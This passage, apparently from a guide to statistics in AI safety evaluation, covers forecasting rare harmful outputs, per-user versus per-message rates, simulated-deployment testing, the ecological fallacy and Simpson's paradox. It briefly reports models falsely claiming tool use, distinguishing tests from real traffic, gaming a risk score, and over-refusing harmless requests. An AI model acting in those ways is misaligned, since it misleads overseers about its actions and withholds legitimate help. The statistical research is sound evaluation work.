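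The same curve can help forecast the chance of at least one failure, $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the failure probability of query $i$. This chance can be high even if no single query is very risky. If 100,000 queries each have a failure probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They measured the probability that four models would produce one specific harmful sentence in response to each query, which takes much less compute than sampling many full responses. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the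 highest probability among 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution.

The forecasts' average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude. Since 72% of forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so these errors are small in absolute terms, but a forecast that wrong would be little help in predicting whether a rare harm will occur once or a thousand times.

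In a smaller experiment, the researchers came closer to measuring what a user would receive by sampling full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking them for a key piece of harmful information. The forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would fail more than half the time. None of the experiments went beyond a thousandfold increase in queries, and in all of them the test and deployment queries came from the same source.

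### Later tests of the forecast

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method independently and got worse results. They used prompts labelled toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all 11 models they tested. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

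The forecast can be too low for two reasons. First, a small test can miss a rare kind of query altogether. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request, a test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompts, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. No line fitted to the other prompts' scores would predict this. Second, the highest scores may not follow a straight line, in which case extending the line makes the error larger.

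This was not a repeat of the original experiment, since a repeat would have required releasing potentially dangerous material, and the first word of a response is a narrow measure of harm. But the difference in results is plausible, because Jones and colleagues generated all the queries about a substance from a single instruction. A sample of those queries probably resembled the rest, whereas real users' prompts are more varied. Schwarzer and Niekum also show that when the straight line holds, random error tends to make the forecast too high, which is consistent with the original forecasts being too low only 34% of the time.

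Their remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. On the toxic prompts, a version of this training that changed the model very little cut the squared error to about a third. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may improve its score without becoming safer.

Angell and colleagues got more encouraging forecasts when they used the estimated probability of any harmful response instead of the probability of one sentence. They took 7,725 rewordings of their queries, fitted the forecast to 30% of them and tested it on the rest. But they split the rewordings at random, so almost every request in the test set also had rewordings in the fitting set. The result shows that the method can predict risk for new wordings of familiar requests, but it is weak evidence about new requests. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents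 its probability estimates as possible inputs to the forecast by Jones and colleagues, not as a test of it.

### Messages, conversations and users

Developers can also count what happens in real use, where the choice of unit matters just as much. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives initial estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of distress.

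| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of users is three to seven times the share of messages. The two suicide figures are not directly comparable, because the user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The gap would be wider if both used the same definition. With more than 800 million weekly users, even 0.07% is 560,000 people, and 0.15% is 1.2 million, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

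The gap between the two columns also depends on how messages are spread over users. Suppose the average user sends 50 messages a week. If the 0.01% of messages with signs of psychosis or mania came from users at random, they would come from about 0.5% of users. They actually come from 0.07% of users, who therefore send about seven such messages a week on average.

These are rates of distress among users, not of failures by the model. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65% for the first two signs and about 80% for emotional attachment. These are relative changes, so a 65% cut could be from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. The updated model followed the guidelines 91% to 97% of the time on deliberately difficult conversations, with more than 1,000 tested for each sign.

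The argument for counting by user is strongest when the people at risk are few and send many messages. Suppose one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania, and the model responds badly to 5% of those. Only one message in 200,000 overall would then get such a bad response, but a user who sends seven of these messages in a week would have about a 30% chance of getting at least one, if the failures were independent.

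A failure rate per conversation can be much higher than the rate per response. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 84% in Anthropic's multi-turn child safety tests, meaning it failed 16% of conversations. If one bad response were enough to fail a conversation of ten responses, and failures were independent, this would correspond to a failure rate of only 1.7% per response. A reader who compared the 16% with another model's failure rate per response would badly misjudge the difference between the models.

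### Forecasts from real conversations

One way to bring a benchmark closer to real use is to multiply its failure rate for each kind of request by how common that kind is. Yu and colleagues do this for Claude 3 Haiku, using AIR-Bench 2024 for the failure rates and WildChat for how common the requests are. The model failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm prompts and 4.9% of hateful or toxic ones. Because hateful or toxic requests were also more common in WildChat, the estimated failure rates in real use were about 1 and 7 per 100,000 queries. The calculation assumes that the benchmark's prompts are as hard for the model as real requests of the same kind, which is doubtful when designers choose prompts to be difficult.

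Developers can avoid that assumption by testing a new model on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers sample messages at random from conversations with an earlier model, keep each conversation up to that point, and have the new model write the next response. A judge then marks the response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content or lying about tool use. After release, the researchers repeat the measurement on the new model's real traffic and compare the results. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of the GPT-5 series.

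OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares simulated deployment with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had previously caused failures. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the existing tests on the same kinds of misbehaviour. The simulation's typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The simulation also gave the model fewer clues that it was in a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones, but it classified nearly all of the traditional tests as tests.

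The results were less impressive when compared with simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this assumption on only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and was no better overall. It did better on the kinds whose rates changed substantially, which matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model, beating the assumption on eight of 11.

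The largest error was for a behaviour in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real systems, such as how the tools behaved. They estimate that without these differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

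### Harms that build up over many exchanges

The simulation judges only the last response in each conversation, and some harms may not be visible in any single response. Suppose someone asks a chatbot every evening whether to go out or stay in and talk to it, and each time it kindly replies that staying in is fine. A judge who saw each reply on its own would pass all of them, so after 60 evenings the failure rate would be 0%, even if the person had stopped seeing their friends. No average of the 60 marks would reveal this, because the marks would be the same if the person had come to no harm.

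OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance includes exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. This is a pattern in someone's life rather than in a single message. OpenAI can look for signs of it in messages, but measuring the harm itself would require following users over time.

Harm that arises from a series of acceptable responses is a different problem from ordinary failures compounding, and estimates of those failures would not detect it. If each response independently has a 1% chance of being unsafe, a conversation of 50 responses has a 39% chance of containing at least one unsafe response. An evaluator can estimate this from the failure rate per response and the length of conversations. A model may also become less reliable as a conversation goes on, which an evaluator can detect by testing long conversations. OpenAI tested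 a set of difficult long conversations and estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable.

The argument shows that such harms are possible, but not that they are common. It is hard to establish that a chatbot caused someone's isolation, because lonely people may also be more likely to confide in one. OpenAI's weekly figures don't resolve this, since they measure how many people show signs of distress, not whether the conversations made them better or worse. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in their predictions when they simulated several turns instead of one. But they were predicting kinds of misbehaviour that a judge can see in one response, so this is weak evidence about harms that build up slowly.

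Simulating whole conversations also requires a model of the user. Angell and colleagues give a formula that extends their method to several turns, with another language model playing the user. The result would depend on whether that simulated user reacts as a real person would, particularly one who is distressed or increasingly attached to the chatbot.

### Privacy, shifting traffic and rare events

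The best evidence about real use consists of private conversations, so outside evaluators usually can't check it, as OpenAI acknowledges. Even OpenAI's own researchers, Williams and colleagues, used conversations only from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and they left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. People may prefer temporary chats for the subjects that matter most to a safety evaluation, so the measured rates could be too low.

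Public data can partly substitute for recent private conversations. When Williams and colleagues started from WildChat conversations instead, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44 rather than 1.75. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, and its contributors agreed to the release of their conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT. In about 64% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts still correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less, whereas guessing would be right 50% of the time.

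Real traffic also changes, so a rate measured in one month may not hold in the next even if the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may have come from changes to the system's instructions rather than from users. Attackers are even harder to sample, because they change their requests when the old ones stop working.

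Rare behaviours are hard to measure with this method, even with full access to the data. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, such a behaviour could still occur thousands of times. Detection errors add to the difficulty. Suppose one message in 10,000 shows signs of a crisis, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 0.1% of the others. In a million messages, it would find 90 real cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms. A small change in the false alarm rate could therefore change the published figure more than a real change in users' distress would.

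A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, and a sample of that size with no failures would still be compatible with a rate of three per million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where failures are likely, then correcting for the oversampling. This could help with dangers developers already know how to look for. It would not find a failure that depends on a new ability, because conversations with the older model would contain few requests that use it.

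## The ecological fallacy: whether patterns across models hold within one

Many findings in AI safety are correlations across models. Researchers score several dozen models on two measures and report, for instance, that models which refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones. Reading this as a description of how one model behaves from one request to the next is an ecological fallacy. The models are the groups, and the topics, prompts or responses are the individuals.

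### Literacy and foreign birth

The classic example is Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, which used the 1930 US census to compare correlations among people with correlations among places. Of the people aged ten and over, 9.9% of those born abroad were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of those born in the US. Among individuals, foreign birth and illiteracy had a positive correlation of 0.118. Across the 48 states, however, the correlation between the percentage born abroad and the percentage illiterate was −0.526, because immigrants tended to settle where the native-born population was more literate. Someone who had only the state figures would have wrongly concluded that immigrants were less likely to be illiterate. In 2011, Manfred te Grotenhuis and colleagues found that Robinson had used the wrong state data and corrected the state correlation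 to −0.46, which doesn't affect the argument.

Larger groups gave stronger correlations. When Robinson replaced the states with nine census divisions, the correlation went from −0.526 to −0.619. For race and illiteracy, it was 0.203 among individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across divisions. Averaging over a group removes the differences among its members, so averages usually lie much closer to a line than individuals do. A benchmark score averages over hundreds or thousands of prompts, so we should expect strong correlations between such scores even when the relation among single responses is weak.

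The sociologist Hanan Selvin named the ecological fallacy in 1958, in a paper on Émile Durkheim's study of suicide. Durkheim's work suggested that mainly Protestant areas had higher suicide rates than mainly Catholic ones, but this does not establish that Protestants were more likely than Catholics to kill themselves.

### Splitting a correlation in two

The two correlations can differ because a total correlation has a between-group part and a within-group part. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are two quantities measured on every member of several groups. The covariance over all members equals the covariance of the group averages plus the average covariance inside the groups. Dividing by the overall standard deviations gives

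$$r=\eta_x\eta_y\,r_B+\sqrt{(1-\eta_x^2)(1-\eta_y^2)}\;r_W .$$

Here $r_B$ is the correlation between the group averages, with larger groups weighted more, and $r_W$ is the correlation between members' deviations from their own group's averages. $\eta_x^2$ is the share of the variance in $x$ that lies between groups, and $\eta_y^2$ is the same for $y$. Robinson gave an equivalent equation, solved for $r_B$. The group averages are enough to calculate $r_B$ but not $r_W$.

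Suppose three models each respond to requests on two topics. Each pair of numbers below is the percentage of harmful requests refused, followed by the percentage of harmless requests refused.

| Model | Topic 1 | Topic 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55, 15 | 65, 5 | 60, 10 |
| B | 70, 25 | 80, 15 | 75, 20 |
| C | 85, 35 | 95, 25 | 90, 30 |

The models' averages lie exactly on a rising line, so the correlation across models is +1. Within every model, the topic with the higher refusal rate for harmful requests has the lower rate for harmless ones, so the correlation is −1. Differences between models account for 86% of the variance in the refusal rate for harmful requests and 73% of the variance in the rate for harmless ones. The formula gives a correlation of $0.79\times1+0.20\times(-1)=0.59$ across all six pairs.

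The pooled correlation of 0.59 matches neither the correlation across models (+1) nor the correlation within each model (−1), and it depends on how far apart the topics are. If the two topics in each model were twice as far apart around the same averages, the pooled correlation would be zero, while the other two would stay the same.

### Safety scores and general capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested which safety benchmarks measure something distinct from general capability. They put the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning on a common scale, then calculated the single weighted combination along which the models differed most. This combination, which explained 71% of the variance, was their capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer.

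| Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (everyday moral judgements) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 0.81 |
| BBQ, when the text settles the answer | 0.77 |
| BBQ, when the text leaves the answer open | −0.37 |
| Resistance to three kinds of attack on HarmBench prompts | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

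For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely track capability. A developer could therefore present a bigger model's higher TruthfulQA score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

This conclusion is about models, so correlations across models are the right evidence for it, but they are weak evidence about a single response. A capability score has one value per model, so it can't explain why a model answers one TruthfulQA question truthfully and another falsely. Studying that would require a measure of capability that varies within a model, such as whether the model can correctly answer a plain factual question on the same subject. The relation between that measure and truthfulness could be positive, absent or even negative, for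 instance if the subjects covered most in the training data are also the ones with the most popular myths. No later study appears to have tested this.

Ren and colleagues describe one measure that works differently within and across models. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a model gives and the actual outcome, so lower is better. It combines accuracy with calibration, or whether stated probabilities match actual success rates. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time but always claims 80% confidence. In a simple version with one probability per answer, its Brier score is 0.28. If a developer corrects its confidence to 60%, the score improves to 0.24, entirely because of better calibration. A second model that is right 90% of the time and claims 90% confidence scores 0.09. Both models are now perfectly calibrated, so the gap between their scores comes entirely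 from accuracy.

Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with only 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone. The Brier score can therefore be useful for comparing calibration methods on one model but misleading for comparing the calibration of different models.

### Refusal and over-refusal

Researchers have done more within-model tests of the link between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones that still looked risky. It has 80,000 harmless prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused, and about 600 harmful prompts. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing the harmful prompts and refusing the hard harmless ones was 0.89. Cui and colleagues concluded that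 in most models, greater safety comes with over-refusal. This agrees with the strictness factor that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found.

The correlation across responses can be weak even when the correlation across models is this high. Suppose someone picks one of the 32 models at random, sends it one random harmful prompt and one random prompt from the hard harmless subset, and notes whether it refuses each. The published rates imply a correlation of only about 0.18 between the two refusals. This is much lower than the ordinary correlation of 0.79 between the models' averages because which model responds accounts for only about 45% of the variance in refusing the harmless prompts and 11% of the variance in refusing the harmful ones.

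Those two prompts are unrelated. No single request is both harmful and harmless, so a relation within one model has to be between harmful requests and harmless ones that belong with them. Cui and colleagues published refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts on ten topics, such as privacy and self-harm, which allows a rough test. Eighteen of the 32 models accepted at least 5% of the harmful prompts, so their refusal rates vary enough between topics to be worth correlating. The correlation between the two rates across topics is positive in 17 of the 18, with a median of about 0.6.

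| Model | Correlation across ten topics |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 0.05 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, early version | −0.53 |

Within most of these models, then, the pattern has the same direction as it does across models. The exception is the early GPT-3.5 Turbo, which refused 98% of the harmful prompts and 34% of the harmless ones on hateful content, but fewer harmful prompts (86%) and more harmless ones (62%) on violence.

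These correlations are imprecise because each is based on ten topics with about 60 harmful prompts apiece. GPT-4o refused about half of the harmful sexual prompts and none of the harmless ones, and removing that topic alone lowers its correlation from 0.75 to 0.54. Each topic's refusal rate is also an average over many prompts. If developers train models to be strict about self-harm and lenient about sex, the correlation across topics will be positive, even if the self-harm questions that a model wrongly refuses have little in common with the harmful ones it refuses.

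Experiments that change a model's behaviour give better evidence about cause. Cui and colleagues added a system prompt that told four models to be safe as well as helpful, and all four then refused more prompts, both harmful and harmless. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35 percentage points more of the harmful prompts and 55 points more of the harmless ones, whereas for Mistral Large the increases were about 20 and 10 points. The direction was the same in each model, but the increase in refusals of harmless prompts in one model would have been a poor guide to the increase in another.

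Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, altered the internal activity of three open models. For each of 11 kinds of refusal, they calculated how a model's activity differed between prompts it should refuse and prompts it should answer, then added that difference while the model was responding. Adding any of the 11 differences raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. Joad and colleagues chose the test prompts so that each model initially refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones, and the strongest settings raised both rates to nearly 100%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this kind of intervention affects both rates, but not of how much over-refusal ordinary safety training causes.

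*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) provides evidence about single prompts. The refusal rate fell as harmless requests were reworded in steps to look less like the harmful requests used in safety training. This is more useful to someone with a harmless question than a correlation across models, because it suggests that the risk of a needless refusal depends on how closely the question resembles a harmful one.

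Later evidence also casts some doubt on the pattern across models. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models and found a correlation of −0.03 between refusing harmless prompts and responding harmfully to toxic ones. If models simply traded one error for the other, the correlation would be strongly negative. The near-zero result is partly due to one model, Airavata 7B, which refused 41% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts and still responded harmfully to 12% of the toxic ones. Without that model, the published OR-Bench rates give a correlation of about −0.38.

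The two studies also defined failure differently. Al Hasan and Biswas counted a response to a toxic prompt as a failure only if its content was unsafe, while Cui and colleagues counted any direct answer. Errors in judging may have weakened the correlation too. When Al Hasan and Biswas compared two judges, the over-refusal rates correlated at 0.99, but the harmful response rates at only 0.36. Stricter models probably do tend to over-refuse more, but the strength of the link depends on which models a study includes and how it defines failure.

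### A correlation that changes sign

*Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (Ogunade, August 2026), a study of capability, measured a correlation both across models and within one, using the same data. The data were 9,000 test examples in 15 African languages. In each example, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The aim was to find a signal that took little compute and predicted which examples a larger model would get right after a smaller one had got them wrong. One candidate was effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in a model's internal representation of an example.

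Across all the examples, effective rank had a correlation of +0.050 with the change in correctness from the smaller model to the larger one. When Ogunade calculated the correlation within each language and combined the results, it was −0.027, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of signals tested. The study therefore gives no good evidence of a negative relation within languages, but it shows that the positive correlation depended on pooling them.

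The distortion was larger for another signal, angular dispersion, which measures how widely the representations of an example's words spread out. In one layer of a model, its correlation with the gain in the right answer's probability was +0.296 across all examples but only +0.061 within languages. About 76% of the signal's variance lay between languages. Pooling can also hide a relation, as it did for effective rank, whose correlation with the same gain was −0.009 across all examples but −0.127 within languages.

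The between-group share of the variance is not enough to predict the size of the distortion. The formula for splitting a correlation shows that the distortion also depends on the correlation between the group averages. After studying two models' representations, Ogunade proposed that the share alone would predict the distortion, but the prediction didn't hold up when Ogunade added a third model to test it.

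### What group totals can rule out

Evaluators often have only totals. Robinson pointed out that a table's row and column totals do not determine the numbers in its cells. Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis replied in 1953 that the totals do limit what those numbers can be. Suppose a benchmark has $N$ prompts, $F$ of them fail, and $m$ prompts belong to some subgroup. The subgroup's failure rate $r$ must satisfy

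$$\frac{\max(0,\;F-(N-m))}{m}\;\le\; r\;\le\;\frac{\min(F,\;m)}{m}.$$

If 10% of 1,000 prompts fail and 200 of the prompts are multi-turn, anywhere from 0 to 100 of the failures could be on multi-turn prompts. The failure rate is therefore between 0% and 50% for the multi-turn prompts and between 0% and 12.5% for the 800 single-turn prompts, so an evaluator can't tell from these totals which kind fails more often. These bounds describe only the prompts in the test, so they hold however the designers chose them.

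The limits are more useful when failures are rare, because a subgroup's failure rate can't exceed the overall rate divided by the subgroup's share of the prompts. With an overall rate of 1%, the multi-turn rate in this example could be at most 5%. The limits are also narrower when the subgroup makes up nearly all of the benchmark. If 950 of the 1,000 prompts were multi-turn and 10% of all prompts failed, the multi-turn rate would be between 5.3% and 10.5%.

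Totals for smaller groups can narrow the limits further. Suppose the benchmark with 200 multi-turn prompts has two harm categories of 500 prompts each. The first category has 180 multi-turn prompts and 10 failures, and the second has 20 multi-turn prompts and 90 failures. At most 10 multi-turn prompts can have failed in the first category and 20 in the second, so the overall multi-turn failure rate is at most 15% instead of 50%. A developer that can't release individual results can still make its totals more informative by breaking them down by category and including the number of multi-turn prompts in each.

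### Claims about models and the reverse error

Critics of Robinson argue that researchers took his warning too far. S. V. Subramanian and colleagues reanalysed the census data in 2009 and found that the relation between race and illiteracy varied from state to state. A single correlation for all individuals leaves out this important variation. Harvard Medical School reported that the team accepted Robinson's calculations and objected only to later overinterpretation of them.

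Some questions in AI safety are likewise about models. A regulator may want to know whether stricter models tend to be less useful, and a research funder may want to know whether a benchmark tracks anything besides capability. Correlations across models are direct evidence on these questions, and thousands of responses from one model could not replace them.

Reasoning from items to models can also fail, which social scientists call the atomistic fallacy. In the worked example, someone who tested only model A would find that it refused fewer harmless requests on the topic where it refused more harmful ones. If they concluded that stricter models over-refuse less, they would be wrong about the three models. Testing only the early GPT-3.5 Turbo could mislead in the same way, because its correlation across topics was −0.53, while the correlation across models was 0.89.

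### When a relation carries down

A straight-line relation makes the condition for reasoning from models to their members easier to state. Let $x_{im}$ and $y_{im}$ be the two quantities for topic $i$ in model $m$, and suppose

$$y_{im}=\alpha_m+\beta x_{im}+e_{im},$$

where $\beta$ is the slope within every model, $\alpha_m$ is the model's own starting level and $e_{im}$ is random error that averages out. Taking averages gives $\bar y_m=\alpha_m+\beta\bar x_m$. The slope across models therefore equals $\beta$ only if the starting levels $\alpha_m$ are unrelated to the averages $\bar x_m$.

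The worked example breaks this condition. The slope within each model is −1, but the models with averages of 60, 75 and 90 have starting levels of 70, 95 and 120. The starting level rises by 5/3 of a point for each point in the average, so the slope across models is $-1+5/3=2/3$. In practice, the starting level could reflect how strictly a developer trained the model to refuse, since stricter training would raise both refusal rates on every topic. Even when the condition holds and the slopes match, the correlations within and across models generally differ, because averaging removes most of the scatter.

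A similar condition applies when estimating a subgroup's rate from several group totals. *Ecological fallacy and covariates* (Gnaldi, Tomaselli and Forcina, 2015) shows that the rate within each type of member must be uncorrelated with how common the types are in each group. In its example of two polling stations, men vote more than women at both, by 75% to 69% at the first and by 50% to 25% at the second. But men are 20% of voters at the first station and 60% at the second, and total turnout is 70% and 40%, so the totals make it look as though men vote less. A standard method, which fits a line to the totals and extends it to a station with only men or only women, would put turnout at 10% for men and 85% for women.

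The same problem could arise if an evaluator fits a line to a model's failure rates on benchmarks with different shares of multi-turn prompts, then extends it to estimate the failure rate on multi-turn prompts alone. The estimate would be misleading if designers who include more multi-turn prompts also write harder ones. Gnaldi and colleagues point out that totals alone can't reveal this problem, because the residuals from the fitted line are uncorrelated with the shares whether or not the problem exists. They tested three methods of estimating group rates from totals, using individual records from a 2012 primary election in Palermo, and all three gave estimates substantially different from the true turnout by age and sex.

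### Data that would settle a case

To test whether a relation across models also holds within them, researchers need measurements of both quantities for each prompt or topic, using the same prompts or topics in several models. They can then subtract each model's averages from its results and estimate one slope from the deviations and another from the averages. If the two slopes clearly differ, the pattern across models doesn't describe a typical model. If they agree, researchers should still check each model separately, because an average slope can hide exceptions such as the early GPT-3.5 Turbo.

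OR-Bench's design would suit such a test of over-refusal, because Cui and colleagues had a language model rewrite each harmful request in five ways. If a release linked each harmful request to its harmless versions and included every model's responses to all of them, researchers could test whether a model that refuses a particular harmful request is also more likely to refuse its harmless versions. About 85 such sets of requests per model would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, compared with about 13% for ten topics. Testers would also need to send each prompt several times, since chance variation between tries would otherwise make the correlation look weaker than it is. For a model that refuses every harmful request, as Claude 2.1 did on OR-Bench, the correlation couldn't be calculated from any amount of data, because the model's refusals of harmful requests don't vary.

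## Simpson's paradox: when pooled and category results disagree

One model can have a lower failure rate than another on every kind of request but a higher rate overall. This is called Simpson's paradox, and it can arise when the two models respond to different mixes of requests.

Suppose testers send 1,000 prompts to each of two models, some of them ordinary and some adversarial.

| | Failures on ordinary prompts | Failures on adversarial prompts | All failures |
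|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 18 of 900 (2%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 58 of 1,000 (5.8%) |
| Model B | 1 of 100 (1%) | 270 of 900 (30%) | 271 of 1,000 (27.1%) |

Model B is safer on both kinds of prompt, but its pooled failure rate is almost five times as high as model A's because 90% of B's prompts were adversarial, compared with 10% of A's. If a company's users send the mix of prompts that B received, replacing B with A because of A's lower pooled rate of 5.8% would raise the company's failure rate from 27.1% to 36.2%.

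### Simpson's cards and the Berkeley admissions

The effect is named after the statistician Edward Simpson, who described a version of it in *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables* (1951). In his medical example, 8 of 13 treated men survived (62%), compared with 4 of 7 untreated men (57%). Among women, 12 of 27 treated patients survived (44%), compared with 2 of 5 untreated patients (40%). But when men and women are combined, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients survived, so the benefit disappears. Simpson thought it would be absurd to reject a treatment that helped both men and women.

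Simpson also applied the same counts to a pack of 52 cards that a baby had played with, leaving some of them dirty. Among the dirty cards, 62% of the plain cards were red, compared with 57% of the court cards (kings, queens and jacks). Among the clean cards, the figures were 44% and 40%. In the whole pack, half of the plain cards and half of the court cards were red. Here the pooled figure is the sensible one, because a card's colour has nothing to do with whether it is a court card. Splitting the pack by dirt creates an association between the two that reflects only which cards the baby liked to handle.

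The best-known real case is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, which in 1973 admitted about 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, found that women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. When they compared men and women within departments, women had a small advantage overall. This was not a strict reversal, because the departments did not all favor women. A few admitted significantly fewer women than expected, and a few others admitted significantly fewer men.

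### Why a shared set of prompts prevents a reversal

Let $w_{mk}$ be the share of model $m$'s prompts that belong to category $k$, and let $r_{mk}$ be the model's failure rate on those prompts. The pooled rate is $R_m=\sum_k w_{mk}\,r_{mk}$. The gap between two models then splits exactly into two parts:

$$R_B-R_A=\sum_k \bar w_k\,(r_{Bk}-r_{Ak})\;+\;\sum_k \bar r_k\,(w_{Bk}-w_{Ak}),$$

where a bar means the average of the two models' values. The first sum comes from differences in how often the models fail within categories, and the second comes from differences in their mixes of prompts. In the example, the first is −5.5 points and the second is +26.8, which add up to the pooled gap of 21.3.

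If both models answer the same prompts equally often, their shares are equal and the second sum is zero. The gap is then

$$R_B-R_A=\sum_k w_k\,(r_{Bk}-r_{Ak}).$$

If both models get the same category weights and B has the lower failure rate in every category, B must also have the lower rate overall. The overall difference, B minus A, is a weighted average of the category differences, which are all negative. This holds for the item average, the category average and any other shared set of weights.

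This covers most leaderboards. HELM Safety, for example, ran the same five benchmarks on every model, so no model could beat another on all five and lose to it on the mean. When each of two models does better in some categories, their order can still depend on the weights, as it did for the model that refuses everything. That isn't a paradox, because the categories themselves disagree. The proof also doesn't cover correlations, which can change sign when groups are pooled, as Ogunade found with test examples in 15 African languages.

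Models given the same prompts may not answer them equally often if testers vary the number of tries. Software like Pilditch's, which stops repeating a prompt once its estimate is precise enough, may collect 40 responses to a prompt from one model and five from another. Pooling all the responses would then give the two models different mixes of prompts. Averaging each model's results within each prompt before averaging across prompts avoids the problem.

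A much smaller difference between the mixes than the one in the example can still produce the reversal. If 10% of A's prompts are adversarial and the failure rates in each category stay the same, B will have the higher pooled failure rate once about 17% of its prompts are adversarial.

### Standardising to a common mix

The usual remedy is standardisation, which demographers use to compare death rates between countries with younger and older populations. The evaluator chooses one mix, with a share $v_k$ for each category, and calculates what each model's failure rate would be on it:

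$$R_m^{\text{std}}=\sum_k v_k\,r_{mk}.$$

| Common mix | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% ordinary, 10% adversarial | 5.8% | 3.9% |
| Half of each | 21% | 15.5% |
| 10% ordinary, 90% adversarial | 36.2% | 27.1% |

B does better on all of these mixes because it does better on both kinds of prompt. The size of its lead still depends on the mix, so an evaluator should choose a mix that resembles the use in question.

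Standardisation cannot make up for prompts that the testers did not send. With equal weights, A's 100 adversarial prompts determine half of its rate. B's standardised lead of 5.5 points has a 95% margin of error of about 5.1 points, so it is barely distinguishable from zero. The misleading pooled gap of 21.3 points has a margin of only 3.1 points, so a reader who looked only at statistical significance would be much more confident in the wrong answer. If the testers had sent each model 500 prompts of each kind, the margin on B's standardised lead would have been about 3.0 points.

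A category may also contain harder prompts for one model than for the other. If B's adversarial prompts were harder than A's, giving the category the same weight for both models would remove only part of the unfairness. Splitting the categories further might help, but sending both models identical prompts is the reliable solution, because each prompt then acts as its own category with the same weight for both.

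### Where the mixes differ

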